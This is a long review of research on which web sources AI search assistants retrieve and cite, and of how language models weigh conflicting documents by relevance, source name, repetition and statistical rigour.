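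One of the questions required two articles, one on the 1925 Birthday Honours, a list of British awards, and one on King George V. The plain similarity search found the 1925 list but filled the other four places with the lists for 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. MMR with a weight of 0.5 replaced those four with articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath. The results were more varied but still didn't include George V.

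### Different in what respect?

Researchers often call a set of texts diverse without saying in what respect, as Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) complain in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. At least four kinds of diversity matter for an agent's sources, and the sources can have one kind without the others.

Diversity of wording is the easiest kind to measure, for example by counting distinct words and phrases, but it is also the least informative. Five websites might each rewrite the same press release about a fasting trial, giving the same information in different words.

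Diversity of aspects means that the documents cover different parts of the question, such as weight loss and low blood sugar. IA-Select and xQuAD are designed to increase it, and subtopic recall and α-nDCG are designed to reward it. Embeddings capture some of it because they reflect what a text is about.

Diversity of publishers or owners depends on who is behind the documents, which the text may not reveal. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that search engines often ranked two pages from the same site first and second, and that people rating results for ambiguous queries often disliked the second page. Limiting the number of pages per site would solve that problem, but it would not add diversity if one company owned several of the sites or if separately owned sites had copied the same story.

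Diversity of stance means some documents support a claim and others oppose it. Methods that compare embeddings can easily miss this, because a statement and its contradiction often have similar embeddings. Document B in the MMR example, with a similarity of 0.95 to A, could be a copy of A or a rebuttal of it. MMR would penalize it equally in either case, and could remove the only dissenting source as a duplicate.

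A list can be diverse in more than one way, even when it is clear what should vary. Su and colleagues distinguish variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which only one of these changed at a time. Average distance between pairs, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Their natural texts varied by Wikipedia topic, so the results are evidence about diversity of aspects but provide little evidence about diversity of stance.

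An even balance of stances is a doubtful goal for search results. Suppose a developer calculates the Vendi score from stance alone, counting documents on the same side as identical and documents on opposite sides as completely different. Ten documents split five to five then score 2.0, and a nine-to-one split scores 1.38. If nine-tenths of the good studies support a claim, the highest-scoring list misrepresents them. Reserving equal numbers of places for each side risks the same false balance.

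### Diversity for its own sake

Whether more diversity counts as an improvement also depends on how the evaluation credits it. Brouillette and colleagues distinguish intrinsic credit, given for diversity itself, from instrumental credit, given only when diversity improves something else, such as an AI system's final answer.

Recommendation services have good reason to give intrinsic credit for diversity, because someone browsing for films may value a range of genres. But when an evaluation rewards diversity directly, a method designed to increase it will tend to score well almost by definition. The first test of IA-Select had a version of this problem. The algorithm beat three commercial search engines on about 900 queries, but Agrawal and colleagues used the same estimates of what users meant both to choose the results and to score them. They therefore ran a second test on 200 queries, in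 which people recruited online chose the meaning they associated with each query and rated the results. IA-Select still beat the one search engine in that test, but only by 0.869 to 0.860 on the top five results.

An agent's user normally sees the answer and perhaps a few citations, so instrumental credit is the better standard for most questions. A user who asks when the Titanic sailed gains nothing from five different kinds of page if the first one has the right date. For a question about fasting and diabetes, a more varied list could improve the answer by adding a warning missing from the top results, but it could also replace the best trial with a dieting article. Studies of RAG systems disagree on how often diversification helps.

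Rewarding a spread of sources is close to rewarding a correct answer when a user asks for a range of views. A good answer to whether humans are fundamentally good or evil has to include the main positions, so finding sources for each is part of getting the answer right. Even then, the credit should go to positions that people actually hold, and a high spread score doesn't show that the list includes them.

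## Which sources do today's assistants retrieve and cite?

The companies behind AI assistants publish little about how they rank or diversify search results, so researchers study the assistants from outside by recording which pages they retrieve and which they cite. Amani and colleagues have some of the most detailed records, which come from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek who requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The donations contain 171,264 conversations, 143,730 of them from ChatGPT and about 9,000 from each of the others. The ChatGPT conversations span models from the product's early days to GPT-5.2.

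### From results to citations

| Platform | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt | Pages cited per answer | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

The first three columns cover only answers whose search queries were available. ChatGPT's citation rate is based on all its searches, which averaged 28 results per prompt.

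The platforms differ much more in how many pages they retrieve than in how many they cite. All except Grok cite about four or five pages per answer, so citing a low share of retrieved pages mostly reflects a larger pool, not stricter standards. Two ChatGPT models fit this pattern. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser between March and July 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant retrieved 19 main candidates per answer and cited 5.6 pages. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which often searches in several rounds, retrieved 74 and cited 7.8. The two models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. Such figures also become dated quickly, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 Thinking from ChatGPT before the researchers could finish collecting data on it.

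Grok's low number doesn't seem to be specific to the donated data. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries on six AI search products in July and August 2025. They found that 82% of Grok 3's answers cited no website.

It is harder to say why an assistant cites one retrieved page and not another. Jiang and colleagues found that pages with long snippets were more likely to be cited. For GPT-5.3 Instant, 16.5% of the snippets from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.5% of those from uncited pages. Pages that kept appearing when the researchers repeated a question were also more likely to be cited. Position in the results mattered less, since GPT-5.3 Instant still cited 24% of the retrieved pages below position 15. These are correlations, and a page may have a long snippet because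 the search system had already scored it as a good match.

### Uncited pages that support the answer

Amani and colleagues also measured how much of the support for an answer comes from pages it doesn't cite. They split answers into claims and had language models check each claim, first against the cited pages and then against pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by uncited pages, depending on the platform and on whether the answers came from real conversations or the researchers' own tests. In a sample, human annotators agreed with 93% of the models' judgments.

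Some of those claims may have come from the models' training rather than from the uncited pages. They were only slightly less accurate than the cited ones. GPT-4o-mini rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims on a five-point scale. Claims supported by the citation next to them averaged 3.47, those supported only by an uncited page averaged 3.33, and those with no support in any retrieved page averaged 2.84. The main problem with using pages without citing them is therefore that readers can't check the claims and publishers get no credit for them.

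Assistants also cite sources that don't appear in the body of the answer. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 queries to Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, and found that this was true of nearly 40% of the 160,860 citation records they analysed. The researchers work for a company whose business is making brands visible in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in this result.

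### Each assistant has its own favourite sites

Ten domains supplied 21.3% of the results that ChatGPT received in the donated conversations, and ten supplied 32.3% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high on DeepSeek, but Amani and colleagues found neither in Claude's results. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent on DeepSeek and absent from the other three. Claude is therefore unlikely to base an answer about fasting with diabetes on patients' Reddit posts, though ChatGPT might.

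*Navigating the Shift*, a paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues for a March 2026 workshop, found a similar pattern with different questions and an older model. It classified the sources that assistants cited for 300 queries about consumer electronics. Social media and forums made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Claude drew 65% of its citations from independent media and review sites.

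GPT-4o's 8% is surprisingly low given how much Reddit and YouTube appears in OpenAI's search results. The two studies used different models and questions, but a likely explanation is that OpenAI's models retrieve many forum pages and videos and then mostly cite other sources. A list of most-used sites can therefore differ considerably depending on whether it counts retrieved or cited pages.

Some of these preferences follow business relationships. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements giving them real-time access to Reddit's data. Ownership also seems to matter. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 20.0% of the citations in Baidu's assistant Wenxin went to Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, which did not appear on any other assistant. Doubao's top source was Toutiao,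 with 13.6%, and ByteDance owns both. ChatGPT's top source, Wikipedia, had only 3.2%. Ownership doesn't explain every case, since the top source for Alibaba's Qwen was its competitor Baidu.

Google's AI products show a milder version of this. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025. AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's ordinary results, used YouTube and google.com more often than those results did.

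Some publishers also remove themselves from the pool of sources. The same researchers found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, Nature and the New York Times, that Gemini 2.5 Flash never cited. All of them block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that lets a site stop Gemini from training on its content or using it in answers. Google says that blocking it doesn't affect AI Overviews, but AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block it, and the researchers could not establish why. For a question about a medical trial, the absence of Nature and the publisher Wiley from the pool could affect the answer more than any choice the model makes later.

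The model can also steer the search towards particular sites. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Thinking used the "site:" operator, which restricts results to a named site, in 25% of its queries in the first round of a search and 55% in later rounds. They tested only 30 questions, but the result suggests that some of an agent's apparent preference for certain sources comes from the model's queries rather than the search provider's ranking.

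Assistants draw on at least as wide a range of sites as search engines do. Zhang and colleagues found that all six AI products spread their citations over sites somewhat more evenly than Google and Bing, though the difference was statistically clear against both search engines only for Gemini and Grok. An individual answer is still narrower than a page of search results, since the AI products cited an average of 4.3 pages, while the first page of a search engine offered 10.3.

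### How different are these sources from Google's?

Most comparisons with Google use Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten pages with three in common contain 17 distinct pages, so they score 3/17, or about 0.18.

Grossman and colleagues found the same average score between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.16 against the ordinary results and 0.11 against AI Overviews, although Google makes all three. The averages cover the 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources.

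The overlap can be even lower for shopping advice. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 queries such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" and compared the websites each assistant cited with those in Google's top ten. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. For more than half the queries, GPT-4o and Google had no site in common.

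AI Overviews often cite sites that are missing even from Google's top 100 results. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) collected those results for most of 4,706 queries in September 2025. On average, 53% of the sites in an AI Overview were outside the top ten, and 27% were outside the top 100. Zhang and colleagues pooled all the sites from their 55,936 queries and found that 38% appeared in both AI products and search engines, 37% only in AI products, and the remaining quarter only in search engines.

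Ordinary search engines' results differ from each other at least as much as AI assistants' sources differ from Google's. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries and found an overlap score of 0.14, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. On the full set of queries, Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini. By this measure, Google's AI products resemble Google Search more than Bing does. Low overlap with Google therefore doesn't show that an assistant has chosen poor sources.

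Chance explains some of the gap. When the researchers ran the same query twice under the same conditions, the two runs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for Google's ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Differences also build up over time. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found an overlap of 45% for ordinary results and 18% for AI Overviews.

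Another reason is that assistants rewrite the user's question. In the data that Jiang and colleagues collected, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant never sent the user's exact words to the search system. For questions in Chinese, both models searched only in English in more than two-thirds of their runs. Google received the original question, so it was likely to return different pages.

Different pages can still contain much the same information. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main concepts that came up for each query, then checked how many each system covered. Google's ordinary results covered 78% and the AI systems between 71% and 78%, though Google did better on ambiguous queries. These figures measure the range of topics covered, not accuracy.

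The assistants also seem to prefer newer pages. For queries about cars, Chen and colleagues found that the pages Claude 4.5 Sonnet cited had a median age of 148 days, compared with 162 for GPT-4o and 493 for Google. They could date only 44% of Google's pages, compared with 61% of Claude's and 73% of GPT-4o's, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

### Do assistants prefer popular sites?

Studies seem to disagree about whether AI assistants favour popular sites. Zhang et al. and Grossman et al. report that AI products use less popular sites than search engines do, while Amani et al. report that assistants favour popular ones. All three groups measure popularity with the Tranco list, which ranks about a million websites, with 1 as the most popular.

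Both findings can be true because they involve different comparisons. The first group compared the pages that assistants use with Google's top results, while Amani and colleagues compared the pages that assistants cite with all the pages they retrieve. For example, an assistant might retrieve 40 pages from sites with a median rank of 10,000 and cite five with a median rank of 4,000, while the sites on Google's first page have a median rank of 1,000. The assistant would have cited the more popular sites it retrieved, but it retrieved so many obscure ones that its citations would still be less popular than Google's results. This explanation fits the evidence, but none of these studies tested it directly by measuring all three sets of pages on the same queries.

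The gap with Google in the use of popular sites is also smaller and less general than the headline findings suggest. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of Google's results, 36.5% of the sources in AI Overviews and 27.9% of Gemini's. The gap was much wider for the first-listed source, which came from one of those sites in 52.7% of Google searches, 40.0% of AI Overviews and 32.6% of Gemini's answers.

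Unlike most AI search products, OpenAI's models cited more popular sites than Google returned. The sites that ChatGPT cited with GPT-5 Instant in the summer of 2025 had a median popularity rank of 713, compared with 746 for Google. The median was 1,362 for Perplexity, 1,809 for Google's AI Mode, 2,507 for Grok 3, 3,805 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3,912 for Microsoft's Copilot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that every AI product except ChatGPT favours less popular sites than traditional search engines. Their medians support this for Google but not for Bing, whose median of 2,412 means that Perplexity and AI Mode also cited more popular sites than it returned. Kirsten and colleagues found a similar exception for GPT-4o when it could decide for itself whether to search. Its median was 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google, although it cited less than one page per query on average.

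It is also unclear whether the models favour popularity itself. Popular sites may have longer snippets, rank higher in the results or answer the question better, and Amani and colleagues didn't control for these factors.

Several of these researchers treat popularity as if it were authority. Amani and colleagues write that agents "preferentially cite more authoritative domains", but their evidence is the Tranco popularity ranking. Zhang and colleagues use the same ranking as a proxy for perceived authority, and Grossman and colleagues infer from it that Google gives more weight to how reputable a source is. The ranking doesn't account for who wrote a page or what experts think of it. It also scores whole sites, so an anonymous Reddit comment about fasting gets a far higher rank than a page from a specialist diabetes clinic. Popularity is also a poor guide to accuracy, as the gossip sites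 with high PageRank showed.

### Does the programming interface show what users see?

In many audits, researchers send questions through an application programming interface (API) instead of the apps that people use. Developers use APIs to build a company's models into their own software. An API is cheaper and easier to control than a website, but it is only useful for studying the apps if it leads to similar sources.

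Jiang and colleagues tested this for ChatGPT. They wrote 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked each one 20 times on the ChatGPT website and 20 times through OpenAI's API, with closely matched versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. They also collected up to five pages of Google results for each question. The table shows the average share of the pages and sites cited by ChatGPT that each method found.

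| Method | Pages, GPT-5.3 | Pages, GPT-5.5 | Sites, GPT-5.3 | Sites, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results | 9.4% | 6.4% | 26.1% | 22.8% |
| API citations | 12.3% | 13.0% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| All API sources | 22.9% | 22.5% | 38.3% | 38.1% |
| Google and all API sources | 28.3% | 26.2% | 50.3% | 48.7% |

Even together, Google and the API missed almost three-quarters of the pages and about half of the sites that ChatGPT cited. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT also cited only 23.3% of the pages and 40.5% of the sites that the API cited.

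Some of this mismatch comes from ChatGPT's own inconsistency. Over 40% of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and no outside method could be expected to predict those. The count of cited pages also includes some supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a source without displaying them separately. But these details don't fully explain the mismatch. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 117 real product questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and sent each one to the matching API a fraction of a second later. They counted only displayed sources and compared sites instead of pages, yet the website and the API shared an average of only 12.0% of sites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

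*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports an even smaller overlap between the pages that a chat interface and an API cited on questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Of all the pages that either one cited, the chat interface cited 72% and the API 31%, so only about 3% were cited by both.

One possible reason is that the models differ. The ChatGPT website didn't tell logged-out users which model was answering, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had to rely on ChatGPT's own statement that it was GPT-5.6 Luna. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of citations in answers about mental health, has the same uncertainty about the free products it tested. But using the same model might not remove the difference. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) points to the layers between the model and the user, such as retrieval, rules for using tools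 and personalisation, which researchers can't inspect or fully reproduce through an API.

Users of the same assistant may see different sources depending on whether they use its app or its website. Zhen and colleagues compared the mobile apps of the four Chinese assistants with the same companies' websites and found that only about half of the source sites overlapped.

This affects how much we can rely on the other audits. Amani and colleagues used donated conversations and Zhang and colleagues used browser sessions, so both studies show what users received. Grossman and colleagues collected AI Overviews through a commercial scraping service, but they compared its results with searches in an ordinary browser and found that the two matched about as closely as two automated runs did. Their Gemini results came from the API, as did Kirsten and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. Those results show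 what developers get, and people who use the Gemini or ChatGPT apps may well see different sources.

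## When sources conflict, which one does the model believe?

An assistant can retrieve a page, and even cite it, but still give an answer that disagrees with it. If the retrieved pages conflict, the answer has to follow one of them, combine them or state that the question is unresolved. Researchers usually study this step by giving a model a fixed set of conflicting documents, so that differences in searching can't affect the result. They treat a model as believing a source if its answer agrees with that source.

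### Relevance and signs of credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a dataset built from real web pages. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers turned each question into two opposing statements, searched Google for both, and extracted the passage from each page that best matched the question. Two language models labelled each passage as supporting yes or no, and the researchers dropped any passage the models labelled differently. The version they used to test Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

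The model under test read one passage from each side and had to answer a yes-or-no question using only those texts. Each passage was paired with at least five from the other side, and the model saw each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

Wan and colleagues then edited the passages arguing for "yes" to see which changes raised their win rates. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone made little difference or lowered the win rate. Starting the passage with a sentence that named the question raised the win rate substantially. Similarity to the question also predicted the win rate in the unedited passages for every model except GPT-4.

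The study gave the models no web address, publisher or date, so it tested signs of credibility in the text, not the reputation of the source. Some of the relevance edits may also have worked by making a passage's position clearer, since one of them added a sentence written to make the passage's stance obvious.

Later studies added the missing source names and found that they affect answers. Newer models also respond strongly to some signs of rigour in the text, though not always to the right ones.

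### Invented facts from invented sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether naming a source is enough to change a model's answer. The study used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers invented both the facts and the sources, because a model might remember the right answer to a question about real facts, and real newspapers have reputations of their own.

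The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, and changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. For example, one table might give a building's capacity as 250 and the other as 280. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model had to choose between the two values, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each.

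They defined source preference (SP) as the change in that probability when the tables gain sources:

SP = P(*A* | tables with sources) − P(*A* | tables without sources)

*A* is one of the two values, and their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 250 a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.62 when the table with 250 names a government agency and the other names a social media user, the preference for the agency is 0.12, or 12 points. Subtracting the no-source probability removes any bias towards the number itself. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results over all the pairs.

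All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one labelled "No source available". When both claims had sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

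The ranking doesn't show the size of the preferences. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, preferred government to social media users by only 3.4 points.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is not a reliable substitute for this kind of test. Schuster and colleagues asked models to choose the more credible of two sources, then compared their answers with their behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was reversed. Wan and colleagues similarly found that models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with its win rate.

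### Repetition overrides the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against a social media claim that was repeated or came from more than one source. They compared each case with the original test of one government source against one social media user.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
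| Two tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table, naming two users | 6.2 points |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, the models still preferred the government source, although two users still agreed. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to how many people supported the claim. This is a mistake, because the number of people supporting a claim should count for more than the repetition of its text. Truth discovery methods try to avoid this mistake by looking for copying between sources.

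When a claim without a source was repeated, the model usually believed it over a claim that had one. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate to someone who has already seen it.

On the real web, an agent might retrieve several copies of one press release, and a model with this weakness could then reject a better source that appeared only once. The weakness would also help anyone who deliberately flooded the web with copies of a claim. But it may not affect every model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested models in a simulated social media feed and found that the effect of repetition varied by model, with some mild scepticism towards repeated content.

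Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which means they trained it further, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. An unchanged copy of the model, the "teacher", answered without repetition. The copy in training, the "student", learned to match the teacher's answer both without repetition and with it. The training minimised this quantity:

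loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The training examples included only newspapers and individuals, but the researchers tested the result on government agencies and social media users. When a government claim competed with a claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. But the preference for government without repetition also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. When government competed with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

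These figures come from one small model and reflect both the training and an instruction to consider credibility, so the training alone may have a smaller effect. The training also reduced the influence of two different users who agreed in separate tables. A model trained this way may therefore resist being swayed by copies of a claim but give too little weight to independent confirmation.

### Declining to choose

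When two tables disagree and neither has a source, the correct response is that they can't answer the question. Schuster and colleagues offered the models that option. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. The average exceeded 50% in only two cases, for Qwen 2.5 32B without sources (59%) and Qwen 2.5 14B with them (56%). Adding sources made some models more likely to abstain and others less likely.

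The models had to pick an option without reasoning first, so this is weak evidence about assistants that reason at length before answering. An assistant can also describe the disagreement to the user, which the test didn't allow.

### Matching the answer to the type of conflict

Cattan and colleagues sorted their 458 queries into five categories, each of which calls for a different kind of answer:

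| Category | Queries | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Use the newest figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

The researchers first asked five models to identify the category. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65% of the time. The models then answered the queries, and another language model judged whether each answer took the right form for its category. With ordinary instructions, 59% to 68% of the answers did, depending on the model. Telling the models the correct category raised this share by an average of 24 points. Having them predict the category before answering raised it by only 9 points.

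Answers improved the most on questions with conflicting opinions or research. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering handled only 36% of these questions properly with ordinary instructions, and 88% when given the category. It typically failed by presenting only one side or leaning heavily towards it. On questions with no conflict, it often hedged about settled facts.

Giving the models the category label improved how they presented disagreement, but not their choice between competing facts. On the 228 queries with a single correct answer, every model included that answer equally often or slightly less often with the label. The benchmark has only five cases of misinformation, so it provides very little evidence about how models treat false sources.

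### Ambiguity, misinformation and noise together

A search can produce several kinds of conflict at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a dataset called RAMDocs. One question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third gives 1998, a false year that the researchers substituted for the correct one. A good answer gives 1963 and 1956, explains which Michael Jordan each refers to, and leaves out 1998.

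RAMDocs has 500 such questions. Each comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which about 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. When the models read all the documents together, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6%, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen 2.5 72B 20.6%.

Wang and colleagues gave each document to a separate copy of the model, so that a valid answer wouldn't be lost because only one document supported it. The copies answered from their own documents and then debated for up to three rounds, while another component summarised the discussion and produced the final answer. Scores rose to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%, so most answers still failed.

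The number of documents on each side affected the results here too. In a test with two valid answers and no false documents, Llama's score with the ordinary method fell by up to 8% as the researchers gave one answer more supporting documents than the other. In another test, each valid answer had one document, and adding up to three documents for a false answer cut the score by 46%. This resembles the repetition effect, but the documents were not simple copies, so the test doesn't show whether the model was responding to repetition or to a majority.

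The second test was also probably too hard for anyone to do well in. The false documents were ordinary passages with one name or date changed, so they looked as reliable as the true ones. A careful reader who knew nothing about the subject would have little reason to believe a claim that appeared in one document over a claim that appeared in three.

### Newer models and impossible statistics

Commercial models from 2025 and 2026 still do much worse when their evidence conflicts. In one test in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer to 87% of questions when the evidence was sound. That share fell to 32% when a text conflicted with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

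Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, looked at what makes a source persuasive to such models. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, an office chat in which four sources estimated the same number, such as a company's customer retention rate. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three, and the researchers varied how it justified its figure. They measured its influence like this:

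influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's estimate − average of the others)

A score of 0 means the model followed the majority, and a score of 1 means it adopted the lone source's figure.

A source that made a bare claim had almost no influence. Adding a plausible description of the method gave it much more, which is reasonable, and adding statistics gave it more still. But impossible statistics worked nearly as well as valid ones. One source reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the true width would be about 4 points. Across three subjects, Opus 4.5 gave the lone source a score of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. GPT-5.4 gave it 0.48 and 0.58.

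The models could often spot the problem. When the researchers showed them the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the narrow interval as a flaw at least 95% of the time. They were much worse at noticing an impossible significance value in a marketing example, which the best model caught only 23% of the time. In one chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious but still gave the source substantial weight. Its estimate of 52–55% was much closer to that source's 49% than to the other sources' figure of about 82%.

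Pradhan and Goley also instructed the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent. They conclude that such prompts cause blanket scepticism, because trust in valid statistics fell as well. That conclusion seems too strong for some of the models. The instruction lowered Opus 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. The scores of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, barely changed in either case.

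Describing a method influenced the models, whereas Wan and colleagues found that adding references made little difference. The newer models may be more sensitive to signs of rigour, but the tasks also differ. Adding a reference changes a long web passage only slightly, while a description of a method makes up most of the difference between two short chat messages.

Asking a model in general terms to judge its sources may also achieve little. In a preliminary experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) prompted a model to assess the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers. The model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

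### From invented facts to real pages

Schuster and colleagues isolate the effect of a source's name by removing almost everything else that could influence an answer. The two values are equally plausible, the tables look alike, and the model has no memory of the subject. On a real question about fasting and diabetes, the plausibility of each claim, its presentation, and what the model already knows would also matter.

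The biggest difference between invented and real facts is probably that a model may already remember the real ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) says that models' knowledge is reliable for popular subjects and unreliable for obscure ones. It criticises existing methods for deciding in advance whether to favour the model's memory or the retrieved text. An agent that knows the date of the Titanic's departure may ignore a government page that has it wrong, even if the model prefers government sources when the facts are invented.

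The ranking also compares types of source, but individual sources have their own reputations and areas of expertise. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A good model should recognise when an individual deserves more trust than a newspaper.

A model's preference for a journal can depend on the paper's topic. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between papers with equivalent content but different journal names. The models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but only 19% for papers on computer vision.

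Khan and colleagues also used real news stories on 3,855 events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now had the favoured names. Telling the models not to be biased did little to change this. The effect of a source's name therefore isn't limited to invented facts. However, most of these models were small, and their task was to choose an article rather than decide what was true.

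The best evidence from newer agents comes from shopping, hotel bookings and searches for academic papers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, real search results. They compared pairs of items that met the same number of a user's requirements or differed by one, and counted the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item, which met one fewer requirement, came from a site the model favoured and the better item came from a site it avoided, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

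Those items could have differed in ways the requirements didn't capture, so Song and colleagues also swapped the site names on pairs of items. In shopping, a favoured name made GPT-5.6 Luna 27 points more likely to choose the same item, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 39 points more likely. A source's name can therefore affect a choice even when the options aren't otherwise equal, including in recent models with real listings to read.

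The source's name also matters more when the content leaves out useful information. Some agents justified choosing a product with no listed price by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models they tested became less likely to choose the one from the favoured shop, by between 3 and 28 points. The invented facts are an extreme case of missing information, because neither table helps to settle the question. The source's name should matter less when a page explains its evidence, although the experiment with impossible statistics suggests that the evidence may only need to look convincing.

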